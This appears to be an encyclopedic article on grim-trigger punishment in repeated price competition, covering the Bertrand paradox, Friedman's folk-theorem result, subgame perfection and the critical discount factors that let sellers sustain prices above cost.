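# Grim-trigger punishment in repeated price competition: how sellers can keep prices above cost

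## Why does price competition drive price down to cost, and what can repetition change?

Grim trigger is a strategy for sellers who compete on price repeatedly. A seller who follows it charges an agreed high price as long as every rival does too, but switches to the competitive price forever once anyone charges a different price. Economists use the strategy to explain how a few firms with identical products can keep their price above cost, even though any one of them could take the whole market by charging slightly less. The explanation comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others. Friedman (1971) proved the theorem behind it in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*.

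Economists call a price collusive when the threat of punishment keeps it above the competitive level. Collusion is explicit when sellers communicate to keep the price high, and tacit when they keep it high without communicating, each expecting the others to respond to a price cut. Competition law almost everywhere forbids explicit collusion but generally does not forbid tacit collusion, according to the OECD's *Unilateral Disclosure of Information with Anticompetitive Effects (E.g. Through Press Announcements)* (2012). Economists look at the resulting price and analyse both kinds in the same way.

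### A single round of price-setting

In a simple example, two sellers offer the same good, and each has a marginal cost of 20, meaning that one more unit costs 20 to produce. At a price p, buyers want a total of 100 − p units. A seller with the market to itself would earn a profit of (p − 20)(100 − p), the margin on each unit times the number of units sold. That profit is largest at a price of 60, where the seller sells 40 units at a margin of 40 and earns 1,600.

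*A new look at the classical Bertrand duopoly* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2017) formally sets out the standard model of price competition between two sellers. Both sellers name a price at the same moment, and every buyer goes to the cheaper one. If the prices are equal, each seller gets half the buyers. Both sellers have the same cost per unit, which does not change with output, and either could supply the whole market alone.

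What will they charge? Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose both sellers charge 60. Each sells 20 units and earns 800. If one of them drops to 59, all the buyers move to it; it sells 41 units at a margin of 39 and earns 1,599, while the other earns nothing. So a common price of 60 is not an equilibrium. The same calculation works lower down:

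| Common price | Each seller's profit at that price | Profit of one seller who cuts by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 800 | 1,599 |
| 50 | 750 | 1,479 |
| 40 | 600 | 1,159 |
| 30 | 350 | 639 |
| 22 | 78 | 79 |

At a common price of 22, cutting by a whole unit barely raises a seller's profit, but cutting to 21.90 would raise it to about 148. At any common price above 20, a small enough cut nearly doubles the seller's profit, because the seller gives up a little margin and wins the other half of the market.

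Unequal prices do not last either. If one seller charges 50 and the other 60, the seller charging 60 sells nothing and could earn 750 by matching its rival. If one charges 20 and the other 60, the seller charging 20 sells 80 units at no profit and could earn 1,599 by raising its price to 59. The only remaining possibility is that both charge 20. A seller who then raises its price loses its buyers and still earns nothing, and a seller who drops to 19 sells 81 units at a loss of 1 on each. Neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the equilibrium, and profits are zero.

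Little of this depends on the particular numbers. Amir and Evstigneev prove that price at cost is the only equilibrium in which sellers do not randomise exactly when the following holds: for every price p above cost there is a lower price, still above cost, at which one seller serving everybody earns more than half of the monopoly profit at p. If demand never rises with price, and buyers want something at some price above cost, the condition is easy to meet. A seller can choose a price a little above the midpoint between cost and p. It keeps more than half the margin and sells at least as many units as the two sellers sold together. (If p is so high that nobody buys, any price that attracts buyers and covers more than cost will do.)

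The temptation to undercut grows with the number of sellers. If four sellers charge 60, each earns 400, but one who cuts to 59 earns 1,599. In equilibrium, at least two sellers charge cost and nobody makes a profit. The others can charge any higher price, since they sell nothing.

Jann and Schottmüller (2014), in *Correlated equilibria in homogenous good Bertrand competition*, show that sellers cannot keep prices above cost by choosing them at random, or by following a shared signal that privately recommends a price to each, as long as there is a limit to what a monopolist could earn. Their argument, with costs at zero for simplicity, looks at the highest price at which buyers ever end up buying. A seller whose recommended price is between three quarters of that price and the full amount does better to charge three quarters of it. The seller gives up at most a quarter of its price, and it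 now also wins the sale when the rival's recommendation was lower than its own but still in that range. Equilibria with random prices above cost do exist when monopoly profit has no upper limit, but *Bertrand competition in markets with fixed costs* notes that they are excluded by the usual assumptions that demand varies smoothly with price and falls to zero at some finite price, which here is 100.

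Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to produce the price expected from many. *Pricing Behavior*, by Georgiadis, lists limited capacity, differentiated products and time as the usual resolutions. Buyers' habits can matter just as much. In an example from *Application*, an MIT OpenCourseWare chapter on imperfect competition, two sellers can each charge 3 or 5 to a single buyer who values the good at 6 and must pay a small fee to see the prices. If nobody randomises, the only equilibrium has both sellers charging 5 and the buyer not looking. The buyer has no reason to pay to compare equal prices, and a seller gains nothing from a price cut the buyer won't notice. This holds however small the fee is, so the Bertrand result depends heavily on the assumption that buyers always find the lowest price.

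The game is named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who in 1883 reviewed Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 book, which discussed two owners of identical mineral springs. Magnan de Bornier (1992), in *The "Cournot-Bertrand Debate"*, finds no claim in the review that price settles at cost. Bertrand wrote that there was "no solution", since nothing would stop the fall in price, and he seems to have thought that the owners would do better to join forces. The economist Irving Fisher was the first to state, in 1898, that undercutting leads to the competitive outcome, but he did not believe this described real trade. He objected that a businessman, like a chess player, does not assume that his rival will fail to respond.

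Fisher's objection is about time, which Cournot had already touched on. Magnan de Bornier recounts Cournot's explanation that two owners could not keep to the monopoly outcome without a formal contract, because either could profit briefly by departing from it. The other would then react, and the first would be "punished for his mistake". But Cournot's owner does not foresee this reaction, and he might leave the price where it was if he did.

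### The same sellers, meeting again

We can study this kind of foresight by letting the sellers play the game more than once. A single round of price-setting is called the stage game, and the whole sequence of rounds is the repeated game, or supergame. In Ellison's *Dynamic Competition*, the same sellers set prices in each period, and at the end of the period everyone sees what everyone charged. The list of all prices so far is the history. A strategy is a rule that names a price for every possible history, including histories that won't occur if all goes well.

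One strategy is to charge 20 whatever has happened. Another is to charge 60 in the first period and then copy the lowest price of the period before. Grim trigger in the running example is the rule "charge 60 if every price so far has been 60, and otherwise 20". The last two make today's price depend on earlier prices, which is impossible in a single round, so a seller thinking of cutting to 59 now has to consider what the rival will charge tomorrow.

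Repetition does not force sellers to respond to past prices. If each seller's rule is to charge 20 whatever has happened, neither can gain by deviating after any history, and every period looks like the one-shot game. Ellison points out that such an equilibrium always exists alongside any collusive ones. The theory therefore describes what sellers could sustain, but something outside it must determine which equilibrium they play.

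A seller at a common price of 60 who considers a cut to 59 must weigh an extra 799 today against profits in later periods, and for this it needs a rate of exchange between the two. The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of one unit of profit next period. It lies between 0 and 1. A unit of profit two periods away is worth δ², and so on, so a seller who expects 800 in every period, starting now, values the whole stream at

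800 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 800 / (1 − δ).

The sum is finite because each term is smaller than the one before by the same proportion. It is 8,000 when δ = 0.9 and 1,600 when δ = 0.5.

The value of δ depends on the interest rate and on the chance that the market will continue. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, note that if a firm faces no risk and can borrow and lend freely at a rate R per period, then δ = 1/(1 + R). Interest of 5 per cent gives a δ of about 0.95. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Infinitely Repeated Games*, observe that the same sum describes a player who cares about the future as much as the present but expects the game to end after each round with probability 1 − δ. The two effects multiply, so with interest of 5 per cent and a one-in-ten chance that the market closes after each period,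 δ is 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86. A seller may therefore have a low δ because it is impatient or because the market might soon close.

### Why the end must not be known

Suppose instead that the two sellers know the market will last exactly ten periods. In period 10 there are no later periods to consider, so they face the one-shot game whatever happened before, and both charge 20. Since prices in period 10 will be 20 in any case, nothing a seller does in period 9 can be rewarded or punished later, so both charge 20 in period 9 too. The same reasoning applies to period 8 and every earlier period. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it rules out a high price in any period, however patient the sellers are.

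MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* applies the same argument to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mutual cooperation pays each player 5 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player 0. If the game is played twice, each player knows they will get 1 in the last round whatever happens in the first, so the first round is the original game with 1 added to every payoff, giving 6, 2, 7 and 1. Adding the same amount to every payoff (zero in the price game) doesn't change either player's best choice, so both defect in the first round too.

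The argument gives the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. This requirement rules out attempts to hold up the price with threats that a seller would not want to carry out when the time came. For example, a chain store facing a series of would-be entrants might threaten each of them with a price war. It will not fight the last entrant, because it has no reputation left to protect. It therefore has no reason to fight the one before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first, so none of the threats is credible. *Reputation and Repeated Games* credits this case, the chainstore paradox, to Selten in 1978.

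All this depends on the stage game having a single equilibrium. If it has two, the one both players prefer can serve as a reward in the last round. MIT OpenCourseWare has an example with two rounds and two stage-game equilibria, one giving each player 3 and the other 1. In the first round, the players aim for an outcome that gives them 4 each, though either could gain 1 by departing from it. They agree to play the better equilibrium in the second round if neither departs and the worse one otherwise. A player who departed would gain 1 in the first round but lose 2 in the second, so neither does, even though both know when the game will end.

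The price game comes close to this if sellers may quote only whole numbers. A common price of 21 is then an equilibrium too, because each seller earns 39.50 and would earn nothing by cutting to 20. Two sellers could agree to finish with twenty-one periods at 21, or at 20 if anyone has undercut. Ignoring discounting, that ending is worth 829.50 to each, more than the 799 gained by cutting from 60 to 59, so they could hold 60 until the ending began. If prices move in pennies, the reward shrinks to about 0.40 a period, and the ending would have to last about two thousand periods. If prices can vary continuously, there is no reward, and adding sellers does not restore it, because every equilibrium of the stage game still pays zero.

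To get a price well above cost, then, the sellers need a market with no known last period. The market does not have to last forever. If it has a one-in-ten chance of closing after each period, it will last ten periods on average and will almost certainly close eventually. But in every period there is a nine-in-ten chance of another in which a rival can respond, so backward induction has no last period to start from. If the sellers instead know that the market will last exactly ten periods, they charge 20 from the first period.

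## What did Friedman prove, and why is the threat credible?

Friedman described an oligopoly, a market with few sellers, as an infinite sequence of "ordinary games". The sellers play one in each period and know they will play similar games against the same rivals later. An ordinary game can be any stage game, so his results apply whether sellers choose quantities or prices.

The mathematician John Nash had proposed two solutions for such games. Economists now call the non-cooperative one a Nash equilibrium, and the cooperative one is for players who can make binding agreements. Friedman looked for a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game that resembled the cooperative solution in some respects. In a market, sellers would then get some of the benefits of a cartel contract even though they could not sign one.

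### The general theorem

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) restate Friedman's theorem in a general form in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Suppose a stage game has a Nash equilibrium, and some other outcome would give every player more. If the players discount the future little enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which they get the better outcome. They keep to it until someone deviates, then play the stage-game equilibrium forever.

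To see why patience is enough, let v be a player's payoff per period at the better outcome, and e its payoff in the stage-game equilibrium. Let d be the most that the player could get in a single period by departing while the others keep to the better outcome. A player who never departs gets v in every period, and a player who departs gets d once and e in every later period. Not departing is at least as good if

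v / (1 − δ) ≥ d + δe / (1 − δ),

or, after multiplying both sides by 1 − δ,

v ≥ (1 − δ)d + δe.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of d and e. As δ gets closer to 1, more of the weight falls on e. Since v is larger than e, the inequality holds for any finite d once δ is close enough to 1. In the example with two sellers at a price of 60, v is 800, e is 0 and d is just under 1,600. If δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is about 160, so neither seller wants to undercut.

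The better outcome can vary from period to period. The two sellers could take turns serving the whole market at 60, so that each earns 1,600 every other period. At δ = 0.9, a seller waiting for its turn expects future profits worth about 7,579 today. If it undercut the other seller, it would gain just under 1,600 immediately but lose all of those future profits.

Friedman wrote of "temptation" rather than threat, arguing that the usual notions of threat in game theory "make no sense" in non-cooperative supergames. Temptation concerns a player who might depart and compares the gain now with the losses later. In the example, each seller compares an extra 799 today with the loss of 800 in every later period. Nobody has to announce a punishment or commit to it. Friedman's own solution went further than the general theorem by picking out an outcome at which all players are equally tempted and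 none can get more without another getting less.

In 1973 Friedman published a one-page correction because Proposition 3 of the paper was not true in general. His proof used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a suitable continuous function sends some point to itself. A function sends each point to only one point, but Friedman's mapping could send one point to many, because several combinations of strategies can lead to the same efficient payoffs while tempting the players to different degrees. Kakutani's theorem allows this if each set of destinations is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members, but Friedman's assumptions did not guarantee convexity. He preferred to repair the proof with a stronger assumption, which holds, for instance, if only one combination of strategies leads to each efficient combination of payoffs. The error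 does not affect the inequality above, which starts from a given outcome and does not require equal temptation.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality shows that no player wants to be the first to depart, but not that the players would carry out the punishment if someone did. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) explains that a Nash equilibrium only requires strategies to be optimal in the course of play that actually occurs. It can therefore depend on threats that the players would not carry out if tested.

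The usual test for such threats is subgame perfection, which requires a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those that the players would reach only by mistake. The term is not Friedman's. Selten's Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames* (1994), dates the concept to a paper he published in 1965. The paper's title, which Henderson gives in *The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics*, shows that it was about an oligopoly model with "demand inertia", meaning that buyers respond slowly to prices.

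According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Selten drew inspiration from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had analysed how people make their commitments believable. Schelling had also described the main idea of the repeated game in words, writing in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy "future opportunities for agreement" worth more than the immediate gain.

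Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, writes that Friedman applied Selten's test. Fudenberg and Maskin disagree, writing that he was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibria, although the strategies he proposed also happen to be subgame perfect. In his introduction, Friedman describes his equilibrium as one that fits the Nash definition, which supports Fudenberg and Maskin's reading. It seems fair to credit Friedman with the strategies and Selten with the standard of credibility they meet.

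### The strategy and the one-shot deviation principle

Suppose that n sellers, at least two, each have a marginal cost of c. They want to sustain a price p*, which is above c and no higher than the price a monopolist would choose. At p*, the whole market yields a profit of π per period, so each seller earns π/n. Grim trigger for each seller is the following rule:

- In period 1, charge p*.
- In any later period, charge p* if every seller, including oneself, has charged p* in every earlier period. Otherwise charge c.

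To prove that these strategies are subgame perfect, we must show that no seller can gain, after any history, by switching to another plan. There are infinitely many histories, and after each one a seller has infinitely many other plans, such as undercutting in every third period. The one-shot deviation principle lets us check only the plans in which a seller departs from its strategy in a single period and then returns to it. If no seller can gain from these after any history, no seller can gain from any other plan.

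In his lecture notes for the London School of Economics, the economist Debraj Ray proves this in two steps. Suppose first that a seller's alternative plan departs from its strategy in a finite number of periods. At the last departure, the seller departs once and then returns to its strategy for good. We have assumed that such a departure never pays, so the seller does at least as well without it. Once it is dropped, the departure before it becomes the last one and can be dropped for the same reason. Repeating this removes every departure and returns the seller to its original strategy at no loss.

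This argument only covers plans with a last departure, but discounting extends it to plans that depart forever. In the running example, a seller can never earn more than 1,600 in a period, so at δ = 0.9 everything it could earn from period 101 onwards is worth at most 0.43 today. Suppose a plan with endless departures would gain the seller 10. If the seller followed it for only 100 periods and then returned to grim trigger, which never makes a loss, it would still gain more than 9. But this shorter plan has at most 100 departures, and we already know that no such plan can gain anything.

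Ray also gives an example in which the principle fails because the distant future matters as much as the present. One player repeatedly chooses a or b, and gets 1 if she chooses a infinitely many times and 0 otherwise. Always choosing b gets her 0, but she cannot improve on it by changing any finite number of choices. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, states the principle for games in which the distant future has little effect on payoffs. His proof allows players to choose among infinitely many actions, as sellers do when price can vary continuously.

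### The proof for price-setting sellers

For grim trigger, only two kinds of history need checking. In one, every seller has charged p* in every period so far, or the game is only beginning. A seller who keeps to the strategy earns π/n in this period and in every later one. If it departs for one period, the best it can do is to undercut very slightly and earn just under π. Everyone then charges c, and it earns nothing more. (A seller who charges more than p* does worse, since it sells nothing today and sets off the same punishment.) Keeping to the strategy is therefore at least as good if

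(π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ π.

Each seller earns more by keeping the price above cost than by undercutting if the discount factor δ is large enough. For example, with two sellers, δ = 0.9 and a price of 60, a seller who keeps to that price earns profits with a present value of 8,000. A seller who slightly undercuts it earns about 1,600 once and nothing afterward, because the other seller responds by cutting its price to cost permanently.

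In the other kind of history, at least one seller has already charged something other than p*. Whatever any one seller does now, the others will charge c in this period and all later ones. As in the one-shot game, it can do no better than to charge c too and earn zero. Its choice today cannot affect later prices, because the earlier departure stays in the history. A seller therefore cannot gain from a single-period departure, whatever the value of δ.

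The one-shot deviation principle covers all other plans, so grim trigger is subgame perfect whenever the sellers are patient enough for the inequality above.

### Why sellers would carry out the punishment

The threat is credible even if the sellers are not angry and do not care about a reputation for toughness. Suppose seller A has cut its price to 59, and seller B must decide what to charge in the next period. B expects A to charge 20 from now on. B then cannot make a profit whatever it charges, so it may as well charge 20 too. A reasons the same way about B. Each punishes because it correctly expects the other to charge 20.

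Still, B does not strictly prefer to carry out the punishment. When A charges 20, B earns zero whether it also charges 20 or charges 60 and sells nothing. Subgame perfection requires only that B cannot do better than by charging 20.

The deviator has to join in the punishment too. Suppose instead that each seller looks only at its rival's past prices and ignores its own. If A cuts to 59 while B charges 60, A finds nothing wrong with B's prices and returns to 60 in the next period. B is supposed to switch to 20 and earn nothing, but with A at 60, it could charge 59 and earn 1,599. This wouldn't make B's future any worse, since A will switch to 20 afterwards in either case. B therefore doesn't want to carry out the punishment, so the strategies are not subgame perfect. In Ray's notes, this version is "grim trigger", and the one that also responds to a seller's own departures is "modified grim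 trigger". Only the modified version is credible here, because when the deviator also charges 20, its rival can't gain by charging a different price.

A harsher threat, such as a price of 10 forever, also keeps patient sellers at 60, and the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if A undercuts anyway and both sellers then charge 10, each sells 45 units at a loss of 10 per unit and so loses 450 every period. Either seller could stop its losses by raising its price and selling nothing. If A does so, B has to supply all 90 units and loses 900 per period. Neither seller would carry out the threat, so the strategies are not subgame perfect.

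The harsher threat would not deter A any better even if A believed it. However low B's price, A can charge more, sell nothing and avoid a loss. A's minmax profit, the lowest profit the other sellers can force on A when it responds as well as possible, is therefore zero. Ray (2006) points out in *Repeated Games* that a return to the one-shot equilibrium already holds every seller to this level. A permanent return to pricing at cost can therefore sustain any outcome in this market that some credible punishment can sustain.

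### Payoffs below the one-shot equilibrium

In other games, players can push each other's payoffs below the stage-game equilibrium level. Suppose the two sellers face the same demand and costs as before but choose quantities instead of prices, and the market price adjusts so that buyers take everything. In the one-shot equilibrium, each seller makes about 26.7 units and earns about 711. But if one makes 80 units, the other cannot earn more than zero, because any further output brings the price below the unit cost of 20.

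Fudenberg and Maskin use a quantity-setting market to show the limits of Friedman's theorem. They consider the Stackelberg outcome, in which one seller acts as if it could commit to its quantity before the other chooses. With the numbers here, the leader would make 40 units and earn 800, while the follower would make 20 and earn 400. The sellers cannot sustain this outcome by threatening to return to the one-shot equilibrium, because the follower would earn more there, 711. They would need a punishment that leaves the follower with less than 400.

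Game theorists had known since the 1950s that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax level in a Nash equilibrium. They called this result the folk theorem because nobody had published it. In the simplest proof, the other players hold a deviator to its minmax payoff forever. As Fudenberg and Maskin note, those players might not want to carry out this punishment, just as the sellers above would not want to charge 10 forever.

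Fudenberg and Maskin's own theorem solves this problem for patient players who do discount the future. The players punish for a limited number of periods, and anyone who fails to take part is punished in turn. With two players, this works for all feasible payoffs above the minmax level. With three or more, they add a condition that makes it possible to reward those who punished.

An example that Ray takes from Martin Osborne's textbook shows how this works. Two players each choose A, B or C, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

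| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the only stage-game equilibrium, both players choose A and get 4 each. But either player can limit the other's payoff to 1 by playing C. Suppose both play B in every period and get 2 each. If either departs from this, both play C for two periods and then return to B. A departure during the punishment restarts it.

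A player who switches from B to A gets 3 instead of 2, but then gets 0 twice, so switching is worthwhile only for a very impatient player. Once the punishment has begun, a player who refuses to play C gets 1 instead of 0 today, but restarts the punishment. This delays the return to B by one period, and the player loses 2 two periods later. Refusing is not worthwhile if 2δ² is at least 1, or δ is at least about 0.71. Repetition does not have to make players better off, since players this patient can end up with 2 in every period, half of what they would get in the one-shot equilibrium, even though each responds optimally to the other.

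### Many equilibria

In the price game, the sellers cannot do worse than the one-shot equilibrium, but many outcomes remain possible. The profit π cancels from both sides of the grim-trigger condition, so two sellers patient enough to sustain a price of 60 can also sustain any lower price above cost, such as 50, 30 or 21.

Ray shows that sellers can sustain prices above the monopoly price, although this takes more patience. At a price of 80, they would sell 20 units in total and earn 600 each. A seller that departs from this price does best by cutting to 60, which earns it 1,600, rather than undercutting slightly. With δ = 0.9, a seller that keeps to 80 expects profits worth 6,000, so it has no reason to depart. Both sellers would prefer that they both charge 60, but a seller that cuts to 60 alone sets off the punishment.

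Ray concludes that we cannot assume the sellers will reach the equilibrium that is best for them. Selten accepted that folk theorems are interesting as theory about rational players, but thought they had limited applied significance. He regarded the question of when people's behaviour settles on the equilibrium of the underlying game as empirical.

Uncertainty about the players need not narrow the range of possible outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin also study long games with a known last period, in which each player thinks there is a small chance that another is irrational in a particular way. That can sustain cooperation for most of the game, despite backward induction. By varying the kind of irrationality, while keeping its probability as small as they like, they recover the whole range of outcomes possible in a game with no end.

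Farrell (2023), in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, argues that the theory assumes the hardest part of collusion. In equilibrium, each seller already knows what the others will do, including how they would respond to a price cut. The theory can show whether any seller would want to depart from the equilibrium, but it explains little about how the sellers came to share this understanding. Farrell calls punishment for past prices "bootstrapped" because it makes sense for each seller only because everyone expects it. If all the sellers expected each other to ignore the past, ignoring it would be just as rational.

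He also suspects grim trigger is so prominent in discussions of oligopoly because it is convenient in proofs. Sellers could sustain many of the same prices in other ways, for instance by matching each other's price cuts. Grim trigger requires them to agree precisely on what counts as a departure. Suppose one seller follows it with a price of 60 and the other with a price of 61, and neither knows the other's figure. In the first period each sees the other charge a different price from its own, so from the second period on both charge 20 forever.

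## How patient must the sellers be?

The inequality behind Friedman's theorem holds if players are patient enough, and solving it for δ shows how patient they must be. As before, v is a player's profit per period at the better outcome, d is the most it can earn in one period by departing, and e is its profit in the stage-game equilibrium. The player keeps to the better outcome if v ≥ (1 − δ)d + δe. Rearranging gives

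δ ≥ (d − v) / (d − e).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. Its numerator is the player's gain from departing, and its denominator is that gain plus v − e, the player's loss in each later period. The players need more patience if the gain is large compared with the loss.

For n sellers who share the market at a price p*, v is π/n, d is just under π and e is zero, so the condition becomes

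δ ≥ (π − π/n) / π = 1 − 1/n.

Brock and Scheinkman (1981), in *Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, point out that the undercutting seller can get as close to π as it likes but never reaches it. The sellers can therefore hold the price even when δ is exactly 1 − 1/n.

In the running example, suppose four sellers charge 60 and earn 400 each. If δ is 0.9, a seller who keeps to 60 expects profits worth 400/0.1 = 4,000 today. Undercutting would earn it only about 1,600, so it keeps to 60. If δ is 0.7, keeping to 60 is worth only 400/0.3, or about 1,333, so it undercuts. The two choices are worth the same when δ is 0.75.

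| Sellers | Profit of each at a price of 60 | Extra profit from undercutting, just under | Critical discount factor | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 800 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 533 | 1,067 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 320 | 1,280 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 10 | 160 | 1,440 | 0.90 | 11.1% |
| 100 | 16 | 1,584 | 0.99 | 1.01% |

With more sellers, each has more to gain from taking the whole market and less to lose from a price war. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of sellers with a δ of about 0.6. Two of them could keep the monopoly price, but three would have to charge cost. A merger that reduces three sellers to two could therefore raise the price from cost to the monopoly level.

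The last column applies when δ depends only on an interest rate R per period. A seller who undercuts gains n − 1 times its usual profit once, and loses its usual profit in every later period. One unit of profit in every period from the next one onwards is worth 1/R today. The sellers can therefore hold the price if 1/R is at least n − 1, or

R ≤ 1/(n − 1).

### Why demand and cost make no difference

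The critical discount factor depends on the number of sellers but not on demand, cost or the agreed price, because these affect π, which cancels. If the number of buyers in the example doubled, each of the four sellers at δ = 0.9 would compare 8,000 with 3,200 instead of 4,000 with 1,600. Brock and Scheinkman expect something similar in more general models, because conditions that make a cartel more profitable also tend to make cheating more profitable.

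A lower price doesn't help impatient sellers either. At a price of 30, the whole market yields 700, so each of the four sellers earns 175. With δ at 0.7, keeping to 30 is worth about 583, less than the 700 from undercutting. The lecture slides *Analysis of supergames* derive the same condition for every price between cost and the monopoly price, so sellers who can hold any one of these prices can hold all of them.

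The critical discount factor starts to rise once the price exceeds the monopoly price. For two sellers, the general formula gives 0.5 at a price of 60 and (1,600 − 600)/1,600, or 0.625, at a price of 80.

Ivaldi and colleagues warn that this sharp switch from no collusion to full collusion is special to the simple model. In other markets, sellers can often hold a somewhat higher price if they are somewhat more patient. The quantity-setting version of the example shows this. If two sellers make 20 units each, the price is 60 and each earns 800. One who departs does best to make 30 units, which lowers the price to 50 and earns it 900. In the one-shot equilibrium, each earns about 711. The critical discount factor is therefore

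(900 − 800) / (900 − 711) ≈ 0.53.

At a δ of 0.4, these two sellers can't keep the price at 60, but they can hold it at about 56.60 by producing slightly more. The one-shot equilibrium price is 46.70. If they set prices instead of quantities, the price at the same δ is 20.

Two sellers thus need slightly less patience to keep the monopoly price when they choose prices than when they choose quantities. With three or more sellers, Brock and Scheinkman's formulas give the opposite order. Three sellers need a δ of 0.67 if they set prices and 0.57 if they set quantities, and ten sellers need 0.90 and 0.75. A seller who undercuts on price takes the whole market but loses all its later profits, while one who raises its output gains less and loses less. As the number of sellers grows, the temptation to undercut on price grows faster than the temptation to raise output.

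### Why no other punishment helps

So far, the condition shows only that grim trigger fails when δ is below 1 − 1/n. But in that case the sellers also can't keep prices above cost by using a cleverer punishment, taking turns serving the market, or starting with a low price and promising a higher one later.

To see why, take any equilibrium of the repeated game in which the sellers do not randomise. Let Π(t) be the whole market's profit in period t. Let W(t) be the value, at that date, of all the market's profits from period t onwards. Then

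W(t) = Π(t) + δW(t + 1).

In period t, any seller could slightly undercut the lowest price and earn just under Π(t), or more if that price is above the monopoly price. However the others respond, it never has to make a loss afterwards, since it can always charge c. To keep a seller from undercutting, the equilibrium must therefore give it profits worth at least Π(t) from this period onwards. This is true of all n sellers, so together they must expect at least nΠ(t):

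W(t) ≥ nΠ(t).

From the first equation, Π(t) is W(t) − δW(t + 1). Substituting this and rearranging gives

W(t + 1) ≥ [(1 − 1/n) / δ] × W(t).

If δ is less than 1 − 1/n, the number in square brackets is greater than 1. If W is ever positive, it must then grow by at least this factor every period, without limit. But W can't exceed the monopoly profit divided by 1 − δ, because the market never yields more than the monopoly profit in a period. So W must always be zero, and the sellers earn nothing in any period.

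Suppose, for example, that the four sellers have a δ of 0.7 and try to start at a price of only 22. The market yields 156 in the first period, so each seller must expect profits worth at least 156, and all four together at least 624. Of this, 468 must come from later periods, which is worth about 669 when the second period arrives. The required value rises by about 7 per cent a period. After 32 periods it exceeds 5,333, the value of charging the monopoly price forever, so the sellers would need more profit than their buyers could provide.

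The argument holds even if the punishment is not credible, so even a threat to charge 10 forever would not help. It also holds for any division of the market, including taking turns.

Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, extend the result to sellers who are not equally patient. If the sellers can divide the market as they like, they can keep the price above cost when their average discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n. If the average is lower, the price equals cost in every period of every equilibrium. Suppose one of two sellers has a δ of 0.8 and the other 0.3, for an average of 0.55, which is above the required 0.5. If market shares are fixed, a seller will undercut unless its share is at least 1 − δ. The patient seller needs 20 per cent of the market and the impatient one 70 per cent, so both can be satisfied. An equal split would fail because the impatient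 seller would undercut.

### How quickly rivals respond

The grim-trigger calculation assumes that rivals respond in the period after a price cut. If they take L periods, the seller who undercuts earns π in each of those periods instead of only once. Keeping to the agreed price is then at least as good if

(π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ π(1 − δ^L) / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n.

If L is 2, two sellers need a δ of about 0.71 instead of 0.50. Ivaldi and colleagues obtain the same condition for two sellers who compete only once every L periods, and for two who sell every period but fix their prices for L periods at a time. The cause of the delay doesn't matter, because in each case the seller compares the same share of the market's profit with the same discounted loss.

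At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, two sellers could keep a high price even if the response to a price cut took 14 years. The longest workable delay is about eight years for three sellers, just over two years for ten, and about 75 days for a hundred. Ellison (2022), in a lecture at MIT, gives the example of two defence companies competing for fighter-jet orders that come once every 15 years. At 5 per cent interest, a euro of profit 15 years from now is worth about 0.48 euros today, just under the 0.5 that two sellers need, so either company would undercut the other.

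Buyers can deliberately lengthen the delay. Ivaldi and colleagues report that the US government bought vaccines in bulk to undermine collusion, so its auctions were larger and less frequent. If every order grows in the same proportion, order size cancels out of the condition, as π did before, but the longer wait between auctions still makes a high price harder to sustain.

### If the market may end, grow or attract entrants

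The risk that the market will close affects sellers in the same way as a higher interest rate. If interest is 5 per cent per period and the market has a one-in-ten chance of closing each period, δ is about 0.86 and at most seven sellers can keep the price above cost, compared with 21 if the market is certain to continue.

Experimenters can use a random ending to imitate discounting, a method that Roth and Murnighan introduced in 1978. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), two sellers with no costs choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and after each round there is a 95 per cent chance of another. If both charge 4, each earns 120 a round. If one cuts to 3, it earns 180 in that round. If both then charge 1, which is an equilibrium of the single round, each earns 30 a round. The critical discount factor is (180 − 120)/(180 − 30), or 0.4, so a 95 per cent chance of continuing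 is more than enough for grim trigger to hold the price at 4. The threshold is below the usual 0.5 because the smallest possible cut, one unit, is a quarter of the price. It would be about 0.33 if the sellers earned nothing during the punishment.

Growth has the opposite effect to a possible ending. Suppose that demand at every price grows by a proportion g each period. Later profits are then larger, and the condition becomes

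(1 + g)δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Four sellers with a δ of 0.7 can't hold a high price in a market of constant size. They can if the market grows by 8 per cent a period, because (1 + g)δ is then 0.756. In a market that halves every period, even two sellers with a δ of 0.9 can't hold a high price, because they have too little future profit to lose. Ellison suggests that collusion may break down for this reason when a new technology is about to replace a product.

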